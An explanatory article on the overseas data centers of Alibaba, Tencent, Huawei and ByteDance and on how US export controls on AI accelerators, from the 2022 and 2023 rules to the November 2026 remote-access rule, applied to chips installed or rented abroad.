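# Overseas data centers of Chinese cloud companies and US chip export controls

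## What an overseas cloud region is and how US chip controls work

Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and other Chinese technology companies sell or use computing power in data centers outside China, including in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Europe. More and more of that computing is for artificial intelligence (AI), which needs accelerators, or chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China. For years the restrictions depended on where a chip went and, later, on who bought it, so a Chinese company could often use chips abroad that it could not bring into China. A US rule on remote use changed that on November 19, 2026.

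ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has leased servers with H100 chips in Malaysia from a company named Aolani Cloud since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. When the lease began, Nvidia needed a license to send an H100 to China, and US officials refused such requests by default. Nvidia typically needed no license to send the same chip to Malaysia.

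In early 2026 the plans grew to about 500 rack-sized systems holding some 36,000 B200s, which Aolani would install for ByteDance's use at a cost of around $2.5 billion. At the time, Aolani had roughly $100 million of hardware in operation. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which stayed off limits to China even after Washington loosened its rules that January, as The Decoder notes in *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani said that it followed all export rules and that its customers do not own the chips or have any claim over them. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the rules are designed to let companies build and run clouds outside controlled countries.

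### Regions, zones and who owns what

Cloud companies divide their networks into regions. Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and zones* defines a region as a geographic area that contains the company's data centers. Each region is named after a city and divided into zones with independent power and networking, so that a failure in one zone leaves the others running. Alibaba lists two regions in Malaysia: Kuala Lumpur, with three zones, and Johor, with two. Tencent Cloud's *Regions and Zones* gives nearly the same definitions but calls the smaller unit an "availability zone", which is the more common term.

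A region is the location a customer selects when ordering a virtual server. A region's listing does not show who owns the building, and it is weak evidence that the site has any accelerators, because Alibaba does not offer every product in every region. The number of regions abroad therefore measures a company's geographic reach, and only very loosely its capacity for AI.

Ownership matters more for export controls, and different companies can own the building, own the servers, and hold the contract with the end users. A cloud company can do all three. It can also rent space in someone else's building, an arrangement called colocation, in which the landlord supplies the hall, electricity and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers. The tenant still buys and owns its chips. A neocloud is a company whose main business is buying accelerators and renting out their computing power. Its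 customer may be a single large technology company, which uses the rented machines to serve its own users.

| Arrangement | Building | Servers and chips | What the Chinese company holds | Who deals with the final users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data center | Chinese company | Chinese company | Everything | Chinese company |
| Colocation | Landlord | Chinese company | Floor space and its own servers | Chinese company |
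| Leased servers | Lessor or its landlord | Lessor | The use of particular machines | Chinese company |
| Rented computing | Neocloud or its landlord | Neocloud | A contract for capacity | Chinese company |

The last column is the same in every row, so an outsider who looks only at the service cannot tell the arrangements apart. For example, someone using a ByteDance chatbot in Jakarta cannot tell whose chip produced the answer.

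Governments distinguish between leasing data center space and renting out computing. In November 2026, Malaysia advised its data center operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to seven companies on a US blacklist (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). The advice covers both landlords that have no chips of their own and companies that rent out computing.

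### Four ways to get accelerators abroad

The most direct way for a Chinese company to get chips for an overseas region is to buy them through a foreign subsidiary. The company sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, for example, which orders the chips, takes delivery and installs them in its own building or a colocation hall. This gives the parent the most control, because it can offer the chips in its cloud region, move them between customers and keep them for as long as they are useful. It also makes the subsidiary the named buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, requires a license when a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer itself is. This rule is called the headquarters test.

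In the Aolani arrangement, the lessor buys servers for one customer's use, keeps title to them, operates them and has to raise the money for them. In November 2026, Aolani was inviting banks to join a US$480 million loan for Nvidia chips that ByteDance would use in Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* (2026). Bankers paused work on the loan after the US announced its new rule. A single cluster can therefore involve a Chinese user, an owner based in Singapore, a building in Malaysia, chips from an American designer and several lenders. A change in US rules that affects any one of these can stop the project.

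A company can also rent computing by contract, without asking for particular machines. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, signed a deal with the British neocloud Nscale that gave it access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway. Spring accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US stock listing did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document identified Spring only as a significant customer. Such deals may well be more common than the public record suggests, since readers may not recognize the name on the contract.

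The line between leasing servers and renting computing is blurry in practice. A multi-year contract for a cluster's entire output is close to a lease, even if it isn't called one. In both arrangements, the Chinese company does not buy the chips. Before November 2026, that fact mattered most under US law, although a lease that gave the customer physical possession would have been harder to defend as a mere service.

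The remaining option, which requires no American supplier, is to install accelerators made in China, chiefly Huawei's Ascend line. Huawei has little alternative for its own cloud because of the Entity List, discussed below. Other cloud companies can mix Chinese chips with rented Nvidia capacity.

Smuggling differs from all of these, though news coverage often conflates them. In late 2025 The Information reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was training models on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. According to The Decoder's account, the chips had been physically moved from data centers in Southeast Asia into China. Moving controlled chips to a place or user that the rules do not allow is legally called diversion. ByteDance's chips, by contrast, stay in Malaysia. The two cases look identical in trade statistics because both begin with a lawful-looking shipment of Nvidia servers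 to Southeast Asia.

### When a chip falls under US law

US controls on commercial technology are in the Export Administration Regulations, or EAR, which cover three kinds of movement. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, as when a Malaysian company sells its servers to another company in Malaysia. The definition of export, reproduced on the regulations site CustomsMobile, treats goods in transit through a third country as exported to their final destination. If Nvidia ships a server meant for Shanghai through Malaysia, it has exported the server to China.

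Nvidia designs its accelerators in California and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, but the US government can still regulate their movement from Taiwan to Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* gives several grounds for jurisdiction. The regulations cover everything inside the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is. They also cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. That share is 25% for most destinations, including China, though some products are covered at any percentage.

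The foreign direct product rule is the most important basis for controlling accelerators. It makes a product made abroad subject to the EAR if the product is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment, including testing machines, is a direct product of such technology. Advanced chip plants depend on American design software and tools, so the rule would cover nearly anything they make, but BIS narrows it by adding conditions about the product and its destination. The October 2022 version, summarized in Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*, applied to advanced chips and computers bound for China, and to certain chip-production technology developed by companies based in China.

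The same logic can apply to chips made in China, which may fall under the EAR if the factory uses American equipment. A Chinese company that installs those chips in Malaysia may therefore still be subject to US jurisdiction.

Whether an exporter needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Many goods that are subject to the EAR can be exported without one.

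### Measuring a chip: 3A090 and total processing performance

BIS classifies goods by number, and the number for advanced accelerators is 3A090. A chip's speed decides whether it belongs there. The measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows:

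TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and most of the computation in AI models consists of this step. Chip makers count it as two operations, the multiplication and the addition, which is why the formula includes a 2. Multiplying MacTOPS by 2 gives the figure that manufacturers advertise, in trillions of operations per second. TPP is that figure times the number of bits in each operand, summed over all the processing units on the chip.

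Nvidia's data sheet for the standard server version of the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, with a note that this assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros. The regulation counts dense operations, which don't use the shortcut, so the figure halves to about 989.5 trillion. Multiplying 989.5 by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of 15,832. On 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, at 1,979 trillion dense operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is also 15,832. The formula includes bit length so that the H100 gets the same score at either precision.

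A data center chip falls into the stricter class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also qualifies if its performance density, roughly TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimeters, is 5.92 or more. Without this second test, a manufacturer could divide a fast design into several small chips that each stay below the limit. A lower class, 3A090.b, covers weaker data center chips.

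Aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned, can describe a whole facility. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold for remote use at an aggregate TPP of 12 million, equal to about 758 H100s.

### Destinations, licenses and listed companies

The EAR sort countries into groups. Country Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Macau is not listed by name, so the usual wording in chip rules is "D:5 or Macau". Malaysia, Singapore and Norway are not in D:5.

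When an exporter needs a license, its chance of getting one depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, the application will probably be refused. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application and may well approve it. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200, which computes at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory. The exporter must ship from the United States, have an independent American laboratory test the chips first, and keep total shipments to China and Macau to no more than half of what it ships to US customers.

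The same rule kept the presumption of denial for companies based in China that want chips for sites elsewhere. An H200 for an Alibaba data center in Beijing can therefore get case-by-case review, while the same chip for an Alibaba data center in Kuala Lumpur faces a presumption of denial. Alibaba thus had good reason to rent chips in Malaysia instead of buying them there.

BIS's Entity List restricts exports by company rather than by location. Nobody may send US-controlled items to a listed company without a license, which BIS usually refuses. For some companies, BIS adds a footnote that widens the foreign direct product rule, so that a chip made abroad with American technology falls under the EAR whenever the company is its purchaser, intermediate recipient or end user. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and has such a footnote. Tom's Hardware notes that ByteDance is not on the list.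 This is one reason Nvidia could treat ByteDance's use of Aolani's servers as ordinary business.

These rules did not cover customers who only use the chips remotely. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export involves moving something from one place to another. When an engineer in Beijing trains a model on an H100 in Malaysia, the chip does not move and its owner does not change, so under that interpretation there was no export for BIS to license.

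## Where Chinese cloud companies built abroad, 2015 to 2026

Chinese cloud companies were building abroad years before the US restricted AI chip exports in October 2022. Alibaba Cloud opened a region in Singapore in August 2015 and made the city its international headquarters. It added Kuala Lumpur in 2017, Jakarta in 2018 and Bangkok in 2022, according to *Offshore Embeddedness Beyond the Wall* (Yang and Li, 2025), a study of Alibaba and Tencent in Southeast Asia.

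The sites were also small compared with an AI cluster. Yang and Li estimate that the hardware at each launch cost roughly $50 million. Aolani planned to install 36,000 B200s for ByteDance in Malaysia at a cost of around $2.5 billion, or about $69,000 per chip including the surrounding systems. At that price, $50 million would buy about 720 B200s if none of it were spent on ordinary servers.

### Alibaba: from Singapore to Johor

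Alibaba has also closed data centers abroad. It opened in Sydney in 2016 and in Mumbai in 2018, then announced in June 2024 that it would close Mumbai on July 15 and Sydney on September 30, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Alibaba Cloud explained in a customer notice, *End of service for KMS in the Australia (Sydney) and India (Mumbai)*, that it would invest more in markets such as Southeast Asia and Mexico. The Australian Property Journal linked the Sydney closure to changes that Australia's government might make on data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over data held on its territory. Alibaba did not give that reason, and it may have had too few customers there. Neither city is on its current list of regions.

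Alibaba opened a cloud region in Mexico in early 2025. By July, it had opened a third data center in Malaysia, was planning a second in the Philippines, and had invested in Thailand and South Korea, according to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific's *Alibaba Cloud boosts APAC presence with new AI centre, data hubs* (2025).

In 2025 Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and it expects to spend more than that, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026). Alibaba presents its new foreign regions as part of this plan, but it doesn't say in its announcements of them what share of the money will go abroad. Some of its AI building is in China, including a cluster in Guangdong with 10,000 of its own Zhenwu accelerators, which it switched on in early 2026. The $53 billion is therefore a poor guide to its spending in Malaysia or Mexico.

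In September 2025 Alibaba Cloud said it would open in Brazil, France and the Netherlands and add data centers in Mexico, South Korea, Japan, Malaysia and Dubai within about a year. At the time it had 91 zones in 29 regions. By summer 2026 it had opened a Paris region, added zones in Japan, Malaysia and Mexico, and reached 105 zones in 32 regions. In July 2026 its list of regions still did not include Brazil or the Netherlands.

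Alibaba Cloud (2026) announced a second Malaysian region on June 9, with two new data centers in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore. With the three in Kuala Lumpur, the company has five data centers in Malaysia, its largest presence in Southeast Asia. Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026) describes the move as a way to capture spillover demand from Singapore.

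Half of Alibaba Cloud's 32 regions are outside China, counting Hong Kong as part of China, as the company's list does. The foreign regions are smaller on average, with 40 listed zones in total compared with 65 in the Chinese regions. Beijing and Shanghai have 12 zones each, while Tokyo, the largest foreign region, has five.

Yang and Li also include a region in Ho Chi Minh City, opened in 2024, which is not on Alibaba's list. Elsewhere in the study, they say Alibaba leases capacity in Vietnam from two state telecom companies, Viettel and VNPT, and they may have counted that capacity as a region.

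### Tencent and Huawei

Tencent's foreign network is smaller, and much of it is recent. The company opened in Jakarta in April 2021 and later added a third zone there for the migration of its customer GoTo, an Indonesian ride-hailing, shopping and payments company. In March 2026 it opened a third zone in Frankfurt. By June it had also expanded in Riyadh and Osaka and was planning a Mexican region with two zones (Tencent Cloud, 2026).

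On August 18, 2026, Tencent Cloud (2026) announced its first region in Malaysia, with up to three zones in Johor. Tencent Cloud's *Regions and Availability Zones*, updated on October 29, lists two of those zones as on sale. It also lists the Mexican region, in Querétaro, with a single zone that customers could buy only through Tencent's sales staff. In total, it lists 70 zones in 25 regions, including 28 zones in 13 regions outside China.

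Tencent Cloud also closed its Toronto region on August 30, 2024, citing "continuous business optimization". That year it still listed two zones in Mumbai, but it no longer lists them, so neither Alibaba nor Tencent now offers a region in India.

Huawei's choice of locations differed from Alibaba's and Tencent's. By April 2019, Huawei Cloud had three zones in Singapore and two in Thailand, had started selling in South Africa, and was preparing sites in Brazil and Chile, according to China Daily's *Huawei plans cloud computing nodes in Brazil and Chile*. The US put Huawei on the Entity List that year, but Huawei kept building abroad. In 2022, Huawei Cloud announced regions in Indonesia and Ireland. Türkiye and Saudi Arabia followed in 2023 and Egypt in 2024, Intelligent CIO Africa reported. Huawei Cloud's June 2025 list shows 37 zones in 14 foreign countries, six of them in Latin America or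 mainland sub-Saharan Africa. It shows none in the United States, where Alibaba and Tencent each run two regions.

Huawei Cloud's *Global Layout* lists 103 zones in 34 regions, the company's latest total. This seems level with Alibaba's total, though the two companies may count differently. The cities on Huawei's 2025 list add up to 76 zones, but its total at the time was 96. The other 20 may be partner-run sites, which Huawei mentions in a note to its latest map.

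### ByteDance builds for itself

ByteDance's biggest foreign projects serve its own apps, especially TikTok. When TikTok applied to invest $3.8 billion in Thailand, the stated purpose was to support "affiliated companies", according to Data Center Dynamics' *TikTok to invest $3.8bn in Thai data hosting service*. ByteDance usually leases space from colocation landlords, according to Data Center Dynamics' *TikTok commits $8.8bn to data centers in Thailand*. In Malaysia, where ByteDance announced a 10 billion ringgit (about $2.1 billion) AI hub in June 2024, the landlord is Bridge Data Centres.

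TikTok's planned investment in Thailand grew from $3.8 billion in January 2025 to $8.8 billion over five years in February. In May 2026, the Thailand Board of Investment approved a TikTok project worth 842 billion baht, about $25 billion, to install more servers in Bangkok and two neighboring provinces. According to the Board's *Thailand Approves $29 Billion Investment Wave as Data Center Demand Surges*, the project made up 88% of the combined value of the six projects approved that day. The approval grants permission and incentives, so the $25 billion is planned spending, and the servers may take years to arrive.

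ByteDance first built its European sites in response to worries about data. TikTok is spending 12 billion euros on a program called Project Clover, and in April 2026 it announced a second Finnish data center, a 1-billion-euro site in Lahti, according to CnTechPost's *TikTok wins approval for $26 billion data center expansion in Thailand* (2026). It also has sites in Dublin and Norway. The largest project is in the Brazilian state of Ceará, where a campus with an estimated cost of $39 billion will start at 200 megawatts and could grow to nearly a gigawatt, according to Data Centre Magazine. For comparison, ByteDance planned to spend about $30 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026.

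### The networks by country

Numbers in the table are zones open to customers. "Planned" means the company has announced a site but does not yet list it, and "own use" marks facilities that mainly run ByteDance's services. Alibaba's figures date from July 2026, Tencent's from October 2026 and Huawei's from June 2025.

| Country | Alibaba Cloud | Tencent Cloud | Huawei Cloud | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
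| Singapore | 4 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Malaysia | 5 | 2 (third possible) | – | Own use |
| Indonesia | 3 | 3 | 3 | – |
| Thailand | 2 | 3 | 3 | Own use; expansion planned |
| Philippines | 2 | – | 3 | – |
| Japan | 5 | 3 | – | – |
| South Korea | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | – | – | – |
| Saudi Arabia | 2 (run by a partner) | 2 | 3 | – |
| Türkiye | – | – | 3 | – |
| Egypt | – | – | 1 | – |
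| South Africa | – | – | 3 | – |
| Germany | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| United Kingdom | 2 | – | – | – |
| France | 2 | – | – | – |
| Netherlands | Planned | – | – | – |
| Ireland | – | – | 2 (third planned) | Own use |
| Norway | – | – | – | Own use |
| Finland | – | – | – | Own use; under construction |
| United States | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| Mexico | 2 | 1 (second planned) | 4 | – |
| Brazil | Planned | 1 | 3 | Own use; under construction |
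| Chile | – | – | 2 | – |
| Peru | – | – | 2 | – |
| Argentina | – | – | 1 | – |

The Gulf is a small part of these networks. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei all sell cloud services from Riyadh, but only Alibaba has a region in the Emirates, with two zones in Dubai. Alibaba Cloud tells customers that a partner operates its Riyadh site, which is unusual. Under the headquarters test, a Saudi-owned operator might be able to order chips that Alibaba could not, so it matters whether the partner also buys the servers.

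### Why they went abroad

Many of the customers are Chinese companies expanding abroad. Outside China, Tencent serves the carmaker NIO, the phone maker Honor and several game companies, according to Forrester's *A Tale of Two Engines*. A game company that already runs on Tencent's cloud in Shenzhen can launch in Brazil or Thailand without learning another provider's system, and players get faster responses from a nearby server.

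Another reason is data-residency laws, which require companies to store certain data inside the country. Vietnam has required this for regulated data since 2022. Indonesia requires it for parts of the financial industry, as Yang and Li describe, so a bank in Jakarta may be unable to use a cloud company whose nearest servers are in Singapore. Thailand lets personal data leave only for countries with adequate protection.

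Yang and Li think Chinese companies also build early to reassure foreign regulators, who are wary because Chinese law creates a broad expectation that companies will help with intelligence work. A regulator can inspect or shut down servers in its own country, and an expensive building signals that the owner means to stay and obey the rules. Yang and Li contrast this with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which for years served most of Southeast Asia from Singapore. They also cite an estimate that Alibaba's share of the region's cloud market rose from 3.7% in 2018 to 15.2% in 2023.

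Low prices could explain this growth just as well as trust could. In April 2024 Alibaba cut the prices of more than 500 products, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Cloud to End Data Center Services in Australia, India*. In Malaysia it is marketing AI services to small businesses as cheaper and better than its rivals', according to w.media's *Alibaba Cloud launches two data centers in Johor* (2026).

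Local partners bring customers and some political protection. In November 2024, Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto, attended the signing of an agreement in which GoTo, Alibaba and Tencent promised to expand infrastructure and train engineers. In Malaysia, Tencent was selling more than 400 services through Alto Cloud two years before it opened its own cloud region there. Alto Cloud was a Malaysian-controlled venture, so forcing Tencent out would also have cost its Malaysian investors money.

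Yang and Li note that both companies also set up local subsidiaries, which a host government can regulate without dealing with the Chinese parent. This may reassure a data regulator in Jakarta or Bangkok, but it does not help a subsidiary pass the headquarters test for buying restricted Nvidia chips.

### What the companies disclose about accelerators

The number of zones Alibaba has in Manila is public, but it is much harder to find out which accelerators, if any, are there. In its Johor announcement, the company lists computing, storage, networking and databases, along with several services for AI agents planned for later in 2026, but does not name any chips. Alibaba Cloud's *Available regions* lists all the regions for one product that rents out computing power, but refers customers to a sales representative to find out which GPUs (the type of accelerator that Nvidia makes) are available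 in each.

Alibaba is more open about ordinary processors than about accelerators, which are a more sensitive subject in both Washington and Beijing. In 2025 it named eight foreign markets, including Malaysia, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, that would get servers with a new generation of Intel chips. When Alibaba presented its foreign building plans in September 2025, it also announced a partnership with Nvidia, while Beijing was telling large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. Alibaba said the partnership covered Nvidia's software. It did not say whether the new data centers would use Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba announces partnership with Nvidia despite Beijing's bans*.

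There is some indirect evidence. Alibaba sells access to its Qwen models in Japan, and the Malaysian company YTL AI Labs has built and run AI agents on Alibaba's cloud since September 2024. Large models like these normally run on accelerators. But the accelerators don't have to be in the customer's country, because a request from Kuala Lumpur can go to Singapore and back in a fraction of a second.

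Tencent's public lists are no more informative about chips, and they do not name the buildings' owners. Tencent Cloud's *Service Regions and Service Providers* refers customers to a separate list of third parties for the companies that provide its data centers. Huawei can install its own Ascend accelerators abroad, but its region counts do not show where it has done so.

Little is public about ByteDance's Thai project, despite its announced cost of $25 billion. Electrical capacity is a useful clue to how many accelerators a site could hold, because each one draws a fairly predictable amount of power. The Thai agency gave the capacity of the two other data center projects it approved that day, 200 and 134 megawatts, but for TikTok's it gave only the cost and the provinces. TNW (2026) suggests that ByteDance chose Thailand partly because the country does not mirror US export controls, which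 would make it a convenient place for advanced chips. That is plausible, and the sum does look large for storing videos. But the agency mentioned only servers, storage and processing, none of which need involve a restricted chip. Much more is public about the accelerators that ByteDance rents from other companies, because lenders and stock exchanges ask for details.

### US pressure that did not concern chips

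The US government first objected to Chinese cloud companies because it worried that Beijing could order them to hand over their customers' data, a concern that applies even to data centers without AI accelerators. In 2020, the US State Department launched the Clean Network program, an early attempt to turn other governments against Chinese technology providers. Yang and Li say the program reached more than 50 countries and treat it as one of the moments when cloud computing became a matter of national security. Alibaba and Tencent still expanded in Southeast Asia in the years that followed.

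TikTok changed its American operations under similar pressure. According to TechRepublic's *TikTok to Invest $37B+ Into Brazil Data Center*, it relies on the US company Oracle for cloud services and describes the arrangement as a "firewall" between American users' data and ByteDance's engineers in China. ByteDance also rents other companies' machines in Malaysia, but there the aim is to give its staff the use of the chips.

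In June 2026 the Pentagon put Alibaba on a list of companies that it says have ties to the Chinese military. Alibaba sued later that month to contest the decision, as CNA's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist designation* (2026) reports. This list is separate from the Entity List and does not by itself bar anyone from selling chips to Alibaba, but being on it can deter customers and lenders. In July, Alibaba still listed Silicon Valley and Virginia among its cloud regions.

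## Controls by destination and the gap for overseas subsidiaries, 2022 to 2023

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether it was exporting anything when foreign customers ran programs on the company's computers over the internet. In its cloud opinion of January 13, 2009, BIS (2009) classed computing power as a service because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. That remained the US position on cloud computing for almost 18 years.

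The opinion left some related activity under control. A provider that sends a customer controlled software, or manuals or technical advice that are not public, is exporting them. The results of a computation can also be exports, but BIS did not treat the provider as their exporter because it reasoned that the customer is the one who benefits from sending them abroad. Since the service itself was outside the regulations, the provider had no general duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

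Weapons were the main exception. Americans may not knowingly help anyone make chemical or biological weapons, or help certain countries build missiles, whether with goods or services. "Knowingly" includes being aware that this is highly probable. A provider that knew a customer was designing missiles in one of those countries would have needed a license, but it would not have needed one under this rule to serve a customer training a chatbot.

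The opinion also shows that BIS already had a way to control remote use. One license exception let companies ship computers abroad on the condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even remotely. The condition applied to the export of the machine, so it held even though the later computing was a service. BIS waived it for clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a given customer was using. The November 2026 rule similarly makes the export of a chip depend on who will use it remotely.

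In November 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use online without downloading. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) explains that the foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, but the software stays on the server. DeButts (2014) counts this as the third BIS opinion on cloud services. BIS wrote all three before exporters needed a license to send AI chips to China.

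Together, the opinions left the cloud customer almost unregulated, but BIS could require a license to ship the machines to the data center. When BIS began to control AI chips in 2022, a Chinese company's access to them abroad therefore depended on which shipments needed a license.

### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the 3A090 classification for the chips and 4A090 for computers and circuit boards that contain them. A chip fell under 3A090 if its processing speed reached 4,800 on an early version of the TPP scale and it could exchange data with other chips above a set rate. The H100 met both conditions.

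The controls on these chips took effect on October 21. Anyone sending these chips to China needed a license, which BIS would refuse by default. In January 2023 BIS extended the controls to Macau, because it saw a risk that chips sent there would end up in mainland China.

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still buy the chips, because the main provisions depended on where the chips were going:

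- The license requirement covered exports, reexports and transfers "to or within" China. A delivery to Singapore was neither.
- The new foreign direct product rule applied when the seller knew that the chip, or a product containing it, was going to China. An H100 that went from a Taiwanese factory to a Singapore data center did not meet that condition.
- A separate control covered many other items if they were for a supercomputer, but only one "located in or destined to" China.

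One part of the rule applied to specific companies regardless of destination. BIS added a footnote to the entries of 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, which widened the foreign direct product rule for them. The 28 included the server maker Sugon, the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek, and several national supercomputing centers, but not Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance.

In 2022, BIS could have written a rule for Chinese buyers abroad. It did not explain why it chose not to, but the dangers it described were mostly inside China and applied less clearly to a commercial data center in Singapore. It wrote about military modernization, surveillance and weapons design, and cited the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which it believed were used in nuclear explosive activities.

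The gap covered only chips that stayed outside China. If the Singapore subsidiary later sent its H100s to Shanghai, it needed a reexport license. A seller who knew from the start that the chips would go on to China also needed a license. Sending them there without one was smuggling. The subsidiary could keep the chips in Singapore without breaking the rules, even if all its engineers worked in Hangzhou.

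### The October 2023 rule and the headquarters test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a revised rule on October 17, 2023, which took effect on November 17. In the introduction to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS cited credible public reporting on "PRC companies using foreign subsidiaries to purchase chips" subject to US export controls. It added that Chinese companies were using and running data centers outside China that contained such chips.

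BIS explained that it feared Chinese companies could defeat the purpose of the 2022 controls by "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and training their AI models there. It gave a Chinese cloud provider located outside China as an example of the companies it was trying to reach.

The headquarters test addressed the gap for overseas subsidiaries. From November 17, sellers needed a license to send a covered chip to almost any country if they knew it was for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The test applied to exports, reexports and transfers within a country. A Singapore distributor with H100s already in its warehouse therefore needed a license to sell them to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary.

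BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule to apply worldwide when a company that met the headquarters test was the chip's purchaser, intermediate recipient, final recipient or end user. Alibaba, for example, could not avoid the rule by having a Singaporean middleman place the order.

The headquarters test depends on what the seller knows. An Alibaba subsidiary is easy to recognize, but a new company with undisclosed shareholders may not be. BIS seems to have recognized this problem, because it asked the public to comment on its definition of headquarters and on whether sellers could get the information they needed to apply it.

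BIS dealt with diversion separately, by requiring licenses for shipments to additional countries that it lists because of national security or missile concerns, unless they also belong to certain groups of US partners. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were among the countries affected. BIS would presume approval for most buyers there, since its main concern was that chips might be sent on to China, but it would presume denial for buyers with a Chinese parent. Alibaba's data centers in Dubai therefore came under both a country requirement and a stricter policy for Chinese companies, while its data centers in Singapore and Malaysia were affected only because a Chinese company owned them.

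The new test remained in place through several later changes in US policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the test as existing law and calls the control on remote use a "logical extension" of it.

### New limits on the chips

The 2023 rule also covered more chips. BIS had learned that some chips just outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. It therefore set new limits based on TPP and performance density (TPP per square millimeter).

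| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a (stricter) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a (stricter) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

For example, a data center chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 600 square millimeters has a density of about 6.7, which puts it in the stricter class. A chip with the same TPP and an area of 800 square millimeters has a density of 5 and falls into 3A090.b. Chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centers were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800.

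BIS was more lenient with the weaker class of chips. It created a license exception that let sellers ship them to China after notifying the agency and waiting up to 25 days for an objection. The exception could also apply where the headquarters test required a license for exports and reexports to countries such as Singapore, though not for military users. A Chinese company's subsidiary there could therefore still get some controlled chips without a license, but not data center chips as fast as the H100.

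### The same sale in December 2022 and December 2023

Suppose that Nvidia sells 1,000 H100s to an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, which will install them there and keep them. The sale is hypothetical.

| Question | December 2022 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the H100 a controlled chip? | Yes, under 3A090 | Yes, under 3A090.a |
| Does sending it to Singapore require a license in itself? | No | No |
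| Does Alibaba's Chinese headquarters matter? | No | Yes |
| Does Nvidia need a license? | No | Yes, and BIS would presume denial |

In December 2022 Nvidia could have delivered the chips without a license once it had checked that they were not going on to China and that no listed company was involved. Under the 2009 opinion, Alibaba's engineers in Hangzhou could then have logged in and trained a model on all 1,000 chips.

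A year later, Nvidia would have needed a license for the same sale because Alibaba is headquartered in China. It would have needed one even if the chips were housed in a Singaporean landlord's building, since Alibaba's subsidiary would still have been the buyer.

However, if a Singapore-owned neocloud had bought the chips and rented them to Alibaba, the headquarters test would not have applied, because Alibaba would have received a service rather than the chips themselves. This arrangement remained possible until the November 2026 rule, whose threshold these 1,000 chips would exceed.

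### What is known about purchases during the gap

In the nearly 13 months between the first chip controls taking effect and the headquarters test, a Chinese company could lawfully buy H100s for its own data centers in Singapore or Malaysia. Alibaba already had cloud regions in both countries where it could install them.

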